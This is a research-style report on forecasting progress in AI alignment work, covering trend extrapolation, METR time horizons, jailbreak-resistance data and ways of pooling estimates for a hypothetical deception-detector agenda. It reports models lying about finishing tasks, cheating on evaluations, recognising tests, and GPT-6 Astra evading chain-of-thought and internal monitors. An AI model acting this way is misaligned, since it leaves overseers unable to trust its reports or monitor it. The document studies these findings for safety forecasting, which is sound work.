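Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of forecast on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated each year's change in the logarithm of cost as a steady drift plus a random shock. The next year's cost starts from wherever the shock left it, so shocks accumulate. If the drift comes from $m$ yearly changes and the shocks have standard deviation $K$, the variance of the error $\tau$ years ahead is

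$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more at longer horizons.

Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tend to follow good years, and a version of the formula that allows for this fitted well. The range of likely outcomes can be wide even with a long record. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, yet Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

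Agenda A can't have a long record. A false-alarm rate that stands at 10% and has halved every year was 80% three years ago, and a year earlier it would have been impossible. So the forecaster has at most about three yearly changes to fit, fewer than Farmer and Lafond used in their tests. They also found that faster-improving technologies had bigger shocks. For something that halves every year, their two fitted lines give a $K$ of 0.39 and 0.55. With $K$ at 0.5 and their allowance for runs of good and bad years, the forecast looks like this:

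| Years ahead | Central forecast of the false-alarm rate | One standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.9% to 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.03% to 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0002% to 0.6% |

The central forecast for the rate at the end of 2036 is 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% that the criterion allows, but the chance of meeting the criterion by then is only 71%.

Even 71% is generous for Agenda A. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They decided using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. If safety techniques stalled as often, the 71% would fall to 57%. Several of the 13 were commodities such as maize and crude oil, though, so the right reduction for a research programme could be quite different.

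A plateau can also stay hidden for years. Suppose that 0.5% of the transcripts labelled honest are actually deceptive. A good detector will flag them, so the measured false-alarm rate can't fall below about 0.5%. If the rest of the rate halves every year, the yearly readings will be 10%, 5.3%, 2.9% and 1.7%. A forecaster who fits those four points will find a halving time of 14 months and expect success a little under eight years after the first reading, but the measured rate will never get low enough to count as success. Agenda A is especially at risk because experts haven't agreed how to label its transcripts.

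### Do trends beat experts?

Projections from past data seem to predict energy costs better than experts do. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that they outperformed expert elicitation in a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues. Experts can be wrong in either direction. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, while *Clean technology cost projections* describes many projections for solar panels and batteries as too pessimistic.

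The geothermal paper also describes a compromise for technologies too new to have a trend. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Agenda A's panel could do something similar by rating how much of a detector its builders must redo for each new model, though nobody has a table of past safety techniques to compare the ratings with.

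I expect trends to have less of an advantage in alignment than in solar power. A watt of solar capacity was the same thing in 1980 and 2013, and solar panels don't have to work against an adversary. In alignment, the meaning of a measure may change over time, and people may design attacks to defeat the methods being measured.

 

The forecaster also chooses the horizontal axis. An experience curve plots cost against the total amount ever produced instead of against time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the study of forecast errors to such curves. The equivalent for research is total researcher-years. If Agenda A's total effort grew by 20% a year while its false-alarm rate halved every year, a hundredfold improvement would take the total from 1,400 researcher-years to about 4,700. A plot against time gives 6.6 years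 regardless of staffing, but a plot against effort gives 11 years if the team stops growing at 300 researchers. For water electrolysis, *The structure of technological learning* found that different defensible assumptions, such as how far learning spreads between versions of a technology, can give materially different projections even at the same learning rate.

### The fitting window

Forecasts extrapolated from METR's measurements of AI capability depend heavily on where the fitted data begin. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. The best of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The last column below extends each new trend from that horizon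 to a working month of 167 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years |

METR had no new results for models from before 2023, so the top row's new trend uses the old results for those years. In the other rows, most of the change comes from the tasks rather than the models. The new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

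Farmer and Lafond forecast more accurately when they fitted trends to longer periods of past data, at least up to 16 years. In AI, however, long-run trends have recently underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The UK AI Security Institute also found that the doubling time it measured for cybersecurity tasks had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

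Over a short window, a temporary burst can look like a new trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the pace will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can't keep growing so fast. The forecast to 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for a plateau, a continuation or a dramatic acceleration. Unless the forecaster has a reason to think the process changed at a particular date, it seems best to fit the trend over several windows and report the spread.

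METR is also running out of tasks that the newest models fail, and 16 hours is at the upper end of what its task set can measure. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Near the upper limit, the measured horizon can depend heavily on the scoring rules. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

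Agenda A would meet the same ceiling. On a test set of 1,000 honest transcripts, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise one false alarm on average, and a detector with a tenth of that rate would usually raise none. The testers would need about 30,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.01%.

### Trying it on safety techniques

Few safety techniques seem to have comparable measurements from even three dates. Interpretability researchers sometimes drop a metric, as DeepMind's team did in its work on sparse autoencoders.

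The most striking figures are for safeguards against misuse. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts testing for biological misuse needed 10 minutes to find one for the first of two leading systems and more than seven hours for the second, released six months later. If the time had kept rising fortyfold every six months, it would have reached 280 hours after another six months and about 11,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work, after a year.

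A line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the trend will continue. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that the institute's testers had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. That result can't be added to the series as a third point, because it concerned cybersecurity, and developers defend some areas much better than others. OpenAI also changed the safeguards afterwards, and a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Still, the result suggests that safeguards would not soon take thousands of hours to break.

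The institute says the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, the fortyfold rise may reflect a decision to add several layers of defence at once. That would make the rise a single jump, and any further rise would depend on later decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report does include two series with three points each, from tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for scheming in AI models:

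| Share of samples | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lies about finishing an impossible programming task | 10% | 7% | 29% |
| The model says it may be in an alignment test | 11.7% | 17.3% | 22.1% |

After GPT-5.4, a forecaster could have fitted a fall of 30% per model to the top row and predicted 4.9% for the next one. The result was six times that, which shows that two points are too few to extrapolate from. The figures don't show that GPT-5.5 lies more in general, because they come from a single task and Apollo found no deceptive actions by the model on its other tests of covert behaviour.

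The bottom row rises steadily, but three points are too few to determine the shape of the curve. A straight line reaches 50% at the sixth model after GPT-5.5, while a constant percentage increase reaches it at the third. The series also counts only the suspicions a model writes down, so if a later model stopped mentioning them, the score would fall with no benefit to the testers.

### What the metric is following

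A safety score can improve because models are becoming more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Not every safety measure behaves this way. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). A forecaster can run the same check by comparing models of different ability released at about the same time.

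Suppose a detector's catch rate has risen from 60% to 80% in three years, and this check suggests that better models account for 15 of the 20 points. If the full rate continues, the detector will reach 99% in just under three years. If only the agenda's own contribution continues, at five points every three years, it will take more than eleven years. The shorter estimate may still be the better forecast, since models will probably keep improving, but the longer one is more useful to a funder estimating how much the agenda's researchers add.

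But the faster figure assumes that detecting deception doesn't get harder as models improve, and there is some evidence that it does. The institute tested detectors on models it had told to underperform. On small models, probes worked well at every level of task difficulty, while monitors that read the model's output became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task with tools, both lost accuracy. One possible reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and the detectors misclassify these as deliberate.

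### Thresholds and adversaries

Agenda A's 0.1% false-alarm rate is part of an invented criterion, and the right figure for a real detector depends on how people will use it. A developer that screens ten million mostly honest transcripts a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day at 0.1%. If its staff can review only 1,000 a day, it needs a rate of 0.01%, which would take another 3.3 years to reach if the rate halves every 12 months. There seems to be no agreed threshold for safeguards, so a forecast of when testers will need 100 hours doesn't establish when safeguards will be good enough.

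Attackers also adapt to defences. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including those with much stronger safeguards. A developer that tests each new model against the attacks it knows about should see their success rate fall towards zero, whether or not new attacks are getting harder to find.

Automation makes it hard to track even the effort needed to find a new attack. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Once machines do much of the searching, the hours human experts work no longer measure the total effort, and those hours could fall while the safeguards stay as strong as before.

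Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A falling rate of bad behaviour in tests may therefore overstate the improvement in real use.

### When a new model reverses the trend

One way to catch a model's bad intentions is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that this had become harder with GPT-6 Astra. Astra has more control over what it writes there than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being caught and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according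 to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. Other measures improved at the same time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A forecaster would have seen the problem halve in one release if they tracked flags, but years of progress reversed if they tracked monitorability. The two measures may also be linked. If the monitor that raises the flags relies partly on the chain of thought, some of the fall in flags could be because Astra's chain of thought reveals less.

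For Agenda A, suppose that a new kind of model arrives every two years and triples the detector's false-alarm rate, which otherwise halves every year. Each two-year cycle then cuts the rate by only a quarter, and the estimate rises from 6.6 years to almost 26. If each new kind of model quadrupled the rate, the agenda would make no lasting progress. A forecaster can account for ordinary setbacks in the slope by measuring the detector on the newest models each year instead of on the same model. The slope still won't account for a change bigger than any in the record. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports fears that Astra's design is the start of such a change.

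The tests change along with the models. OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of Astra's release, according to the change log in its system card (OpenAI, 2026), and then published Astra's results on the new versions as well. Running the same model on both versions lets a forecaster join the two series, much as METR did with its old and new tasks. Joining them adds error, and if only one model was run on both versions, any quirk of that model shifts all the later values in the combined series.

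A setback for one technique can speed up work on another. OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought, and probes are an obvious candidate. If funders respond by hiring more people to work on probes, Agenda A's team could grow faster than 20% a year, and extrapolating its past trend would then underestimate its progress.

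## Combining the estimates and checking them

The estimates for Agenda A differ widely, partly because they answer different questions.

| Method | Estimate | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3% to 50% by the end of 2036 (14% with a first-trial probability of 1/50) | Success is possible |
| Difficulty prior | 30% by the end of 2036 | Success is possible, and takes at most a million researcher-years |
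| Milestone plan | 24% by the end of 2036 | The researchers' durations are right |
| The same plan, corrected for overruns | 7% by the end of 2036 | Each step takes 1.5 times as long as planned |
| Readiness levels | 50% by the end of 2036 | The agenda succeeds eventually, at the pace of NASA's slower technologies |
| Attrition | 9% | This is the chance of ever succeeding, with no date |
| Experts | 23% by the end of 2036 | The five people asked are a fair sample of informed opinion |
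| Trend | 6.6 years | The false-alarm rate keeps halving every year |

A plain average of this column would be meaningless. The last entry isn't a probability, the 9% has no date, and some of the other figures leave out the chance that the agenda can never succeed. The 24% and the 7% also come from the same plan, so using both would count that plan twice.

### Converting to a common question

To make the estimates comparable, the forecaster names the assumption behind each one, estimates the chance that it holds, and multiplies:

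$$P(\text{success by 2036}) = P(\text{assumption holds})\times P(\text{success by 2036 if it holds}).$$

This is exact if the agenda can't succeed by 2036 unless the assumption holds. Otherwise the forecaster has to add the chance of succeeding without it.

| Method | Assumption | Chance that it holds | Chance by 2036 if it holds | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Success is possible | 75% | 14% | 11% |
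| Difficulty prior | Success is possible | 75% | 30% | 22% |
| Corrected milestone plan | Researchers can reach every milestone | 28% | 25% | 7% |
| Readiness levels | Researchers can reach every milestone | 28% | 50% | 14% |
| Attrition | The agenda passes every gate | 9% | 84% | 8% |
| Trend | The trend continues and experts agree on labels | 56% | 71% | 40% |
| Experts | None, since they gave the chance directly | – | – | 23% |

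The 75% is the figure used earlier for a problem that might be impossible. The trend's 56% comes from multiplying the 80% of technologies in Farmer and Lafond's study that kept improving by the milestone plan's 70% chance of agreed transcripts. The trend's 40% is slightly too low if a new method could succeed after the old trend stalls.

All of these figures still depend on Agenda A's baseline conditions, which exclude any speed-up from AI. The same method can remove that condition. The 3.6-fold speed-up considered earlier raised the difficulty prior's 30% to 48%. Someone who gives that speed-up a 40% chance would replace the 30% with $0.6\times30+0.4\times48$, or 37%, which would raise the figure in the last column from 22% to 28%.

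### Pooling the results

Five of the estimates are reasonable to pool: elapsed time, difficulty, the corrected plan, attrition and the experts. The readiness and trend estimates are less suitable, because readiness takes its 28% from the milestone plan and the trend is based on about three yearly changes in a detector's error rate.

| | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before conversion (14, 30, 7, 9 and 23%) | 17% | 15% |
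| After conversion (11, 22, 7, 8 and 23%) | 14% | 13% |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, using the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. As with the panel's answers, the plain average is correct if only one of the two experts is right. The geometric mean has done slightly better on resolved Metaculus questions, but those forecasts were people's overall judgments, while most of the methods here model only part of the agenda. So the plain average seems the better default. The choice matters little for Agenda A. Switching rules would change the estimate less than adding the trend's 40%, which would raise the plain average from 14% to 18%.

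The methods share evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Elapsed time and the difficulty prior both use the same ten years of failure and the same guess about impossibility. The 84% in the attrition estimate comes from the spread of the milestone plan. The experts have probably read the plan, so their 23% may already reflect it. One remedy is to average the methods that share the most evidence before combining them with the rest. Grouping elapsed time with difficulty and the plan with attrition, and treating the experts as a third group, gives a pooled figure of 16%.

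Another option is to start from one estimate and adjust it instead of averaging several. Davidson offers his prior as a starting point that readers can raise or lower for evidence he left out. For Agenda A, that could mean starting at 11% and asking how much more likely today's probe results would be if the agenda were going to succeed by 2036 than if it weren't. This makes it easier to notice when you are about to count the same result twice.

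Splitting each estimate into two factors also shows why the methods give different results. The difficulty prior gives 22% and the corrected plan gives 7%, but their timing factors are close, at 30% and 25%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the chance that success is possible at all, which is assumed to be 75% in the difficulty prior and is 28% in the plan. Using 28% in both would lower the difficulty prior's estimate to 8%. A funder with money for one investigation should therefore use it to find out whether experts can ever agree on the labels and whether the detector can be built without probes. Better estimates of the durations would help much less.

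The estimates from the plan and from attrition disagree even more, so their similar results (7% and 8%) don't confirm each other. The plan's figures imply that the agenda has a fair chance of working eventually but will probably be late. The attrition figures imply that it will almost certainly fail, but would finish by 2036 if it succeeded. A funder deciding whether to wait beyond 2036 would want to know which set of figures is right.

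### Weighting models by the failure so far

Davidson gives each model a starting weight, then updates it according to how well the model predicted the lack of success so far, whereas a plain average weights every model equally, whatever its record. In his central estimate for AGI, the starting weights were 30% each for models based on calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% for AGI being impossible.

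Here is the calculation for two models of Agenda A, Laplace's rule and a first-trial probability of 1/50:

| Model | Starting weight | Chance it gave to ten years of failure | Weight now | Chance of success by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 9% | 10% | 48% |
| First-trial probability 1/50 | 50% | 83% | 90% | 14% |

Each model's new weight is its starting weight times its chance of failure, divided by the sum of those products for both models. For Laplace's rule that is $0.5\times0.09/(0.5\times0.09+0.5\times0.83)$, or about 10%. The combined forecast is 18% with the new weights, compared with 31% if both weights had stayed at 50%.

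Impossibility can be included as a third model, in which the probability of success is zero. If it starts at 20% and the other two at 40% each, its weight rises to 35% and the forecast falls to 12%. With impossibility included, a very high first-trial probability can lower the forecast. When Davidson put 20% of the starting weight on impossibility, his chance of AGI by 2036 was 7.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/50 but only 5.9% with 1/10. Early success was so likely under the 1/10 model that 64 years of failure moved most of the weight to impossibility. He takes this as a reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities.

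If the starting weights already reflect the failure, updating on it counts the same evidence twice. This happens when someone gives Laplace's rule a low weight because it predicted success within a few years, and then updates on ten years without success. The update makes little difference when all the models give success a fairly low probability. With equal starting weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, updating lowered Davidson's forecast only from 5.2% to 4.4%.

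Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 10.1*, say that this kind of averaging requires models that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. The five pooled estimates for Agenda A don't meet that condition. An agenda that takes eight years and 10,000 researcher-years would fit both the milestone plan and the difficulty prior, so the weights on those two can only express how much the forecaster trusts each method. The plan and the panel also date from the end of 2026, when everyone knew about the ten years of failure, so only later events can test their predictions.

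### Committing to updates in advance

A useful record of a forecast gives probabilities and dates that others can check. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work", which is too vague to score. A separate probability and date for building the automated researcher would also have given outsiders something to check before the four years were up.

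A forecaster can avoid these problems by doing four things:

1. Write down the full estimate and the main reasons for it, somewhere that keeps old versions.
2. Choose several checks that will resolve within a year or three.
3. For each check, write down how likely it is if the agenda will succeed by 2036, and how likely if it won't.
4. Update by those figures when the result arrives, and score the forecasts of the checks themselves.

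For Agenda A, an obvious check is whether experts agree on a set of transcripts by the end of 2029. Starting from the pooled 14%, suppose the forecaster thinks that this has an 80% chance if the agenda will succeed by 2036 and a 40% chance if it won't. The chances of a miss are then 20% and 60%. If the date passes without agreed transcripts, the odds of success become

$$\frac{0.14}{0.86}\times\frac{0.20}{0.60}=0.054,$$

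which is a probability of 5%. Meeting the date would have raised it to 25%. The forecaster shouldn't lower the 5% again because only seven years remain, since both likelihoods were already about success by 2036.

A forecaster who writes the likelihoods down can test them before the outcome is known. They imply an overall chance of $0.14\times0.8+0.86\times0.4$, or 46%, that the transcripts will be ready on time. The milestone plan gives 51%, but only 19% after the overrun correction. Someone who believes the correction needs lower likelihoods, such as 50% and 14%. A miss would then reduce the forecast only from 14% to 9%, because the forecaster mostly expected it. On-time transcripts would raise it to 37%.

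A miss is easy to explain away if the figures weren't fixed in advance. The team will usually have a good reason for being late, just as the students in Buehler and colleagues' study blamed earlier delays on one-off causes. A forecaster may still depart from the stated update if something unforeseen happens, such as losing access to models' internals, but should record the departure and the reason.

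The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If Agenda A fails, a forecast of 14% will score 0.02 and one of 30% will score 0.09. A single result in 2036 can't show which forecaster had better judgment, and it will come too late to help a funder.

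Near-term checks help, but ten may be too few to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. If three of ten checks succeed, someone who gave each a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who gave each 20% gets 0.22. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster did better, but chance could easily account for the difference. A funder who supports many agendas can collect results faster by asking similar questions about all of them.

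The same checks can adjust the weights on the methods. If the corrected and uncorrected plans start with equal weight and the transcripts are not ready by their date, the corrected plan's weight rises to 62%.

### When nobody can tell that the agenda has succeeded

All of this relies on someone eventually observing whether the agenda succeeded. For aligning superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the observation would come too late.

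The If Anyone Builds It website compares work on superintelligence with astronomy. By 500 CE, scholars had settled on the theory that the Sun goes around the Earth, and they kept it for many centuries, until Galileo built a telescope and saw moons going around Jupiter. Fields normally reach the truth this way, by being wrong until evidence forces them to change. With superintelligence, the evidence against a favourite theory would be an unfriendly system that leaves no survivors to improve the theory. So, according to the site, even three centuries of work without such tests would probably end in the wrong answer.

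Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, published by MIRI, includes an example from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used functions called sigmoids, which turned out to work much worse than a simpler function called a ReLU. Finding this out slowly did no serious harm. He expects the first superintelligent system, which he calls the "first critical try", to depend on alignment methods that are like sigmoids, in use at the time but much worse than ones found later.

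If this is right, the methods in this report can estimate when researchers will believe they have solved superintelligence alignment, but not when they will have solved it, because a false consensus would look the same as a true one. Expert elicitation would do especially badly, since a panel of astronomers in the year 1000 would have been confident and nearly unanimous that the Sun orbits the Earth.

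*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) supports part of the argument with a formal model. It gives conditions under which a catastrophe is possible for a wide class of alignment tests, and warns that one might happen without any sign beforehand. The model doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, so a forecaster can't take a number from it. One way to get a probability would be to assume that training favours simple functions. But how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, so, according to the paper, that assumption alone could make any given function as probable or improbable as one liked. The paper also doesn't claim that the model perfectly represents the real problem.

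Some people reject the idea that everything depends on one try because they expect weaker systems to provide useful evidence. Researchers can make many attempts on systems that are too weak to take over, and some failures will show up there first. Leike takes this view in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post whose subtitle says that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He recalls that it wasn't obvious in advance that alignment would survive a large increase in reinforcement learning. Early models trained this way visibly cheated on coding tests and lied. Under his Superalignment plan, humans would align an AI system that does research and that they could still evaluate. That system would help with the next step, so humans would never have to align a superintelligence directly. He told 80,000 Hours that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to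 do.

The astronomy example also partly supports this side. Galileo was able to learn from Earth that not everything goes around it, because he looked at a smaller system that was easier to observe. Researchers hope to do roughly the same with today's models. The argument depends on whether those models resemble a superintelligence in the ways that matter. They might not, either because new goals appear only at higher levels of ability or because a capable enough model hides its goals.

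Evidence from current models doesn't settle this. Even Hubinger considers most of them pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This behavior counts against the optimists' reading of the models, but it also shows that people can notice some misalignment without a disaster. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because it depends on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

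Agenda A largely avoids the objection, because its criterion is a test on models that already exist. If the testers make a mistake, people can find it and run the test again. Work on weak-to-strong generalisation shows how far a narrow criterion can be from a broad aim. Anthropic had a larger model learn from a smaller one and measured how much of the performance gap between them the larger model recovered. Two researchers recovered 23% in seven days. AI agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. By that measure the work is nearly finished, but the larger model had only about four billion parameters, and the result is little evidence about supervising a system smarter than any person.

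An estimate for a narrow agenda should therefore separate the chance of passing the test by 2036, which the forecaster can check and score, from the chance that a tool that passes would also work on a superintelligence. With a 14% chance of passing, the chance of having by 2036 a tool that would work on a superintelligence is about 1% if the second probability is 10%, and about 13% if it is 90%. None of the methods used for Agenda A estimates the second probability.

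Researchers can gather some evidence on it by testing each version of the detector on the next generation of models without retraining it. If the detector kept working through five generations, Laplace's rule would give it a $6/7$ chance, or 86%, of working on the sixth. That calculation treats the sixth generation as another trial of the same kind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the step to superintelligence to be different. If they are right, five earlier passes would provide little reassurance.
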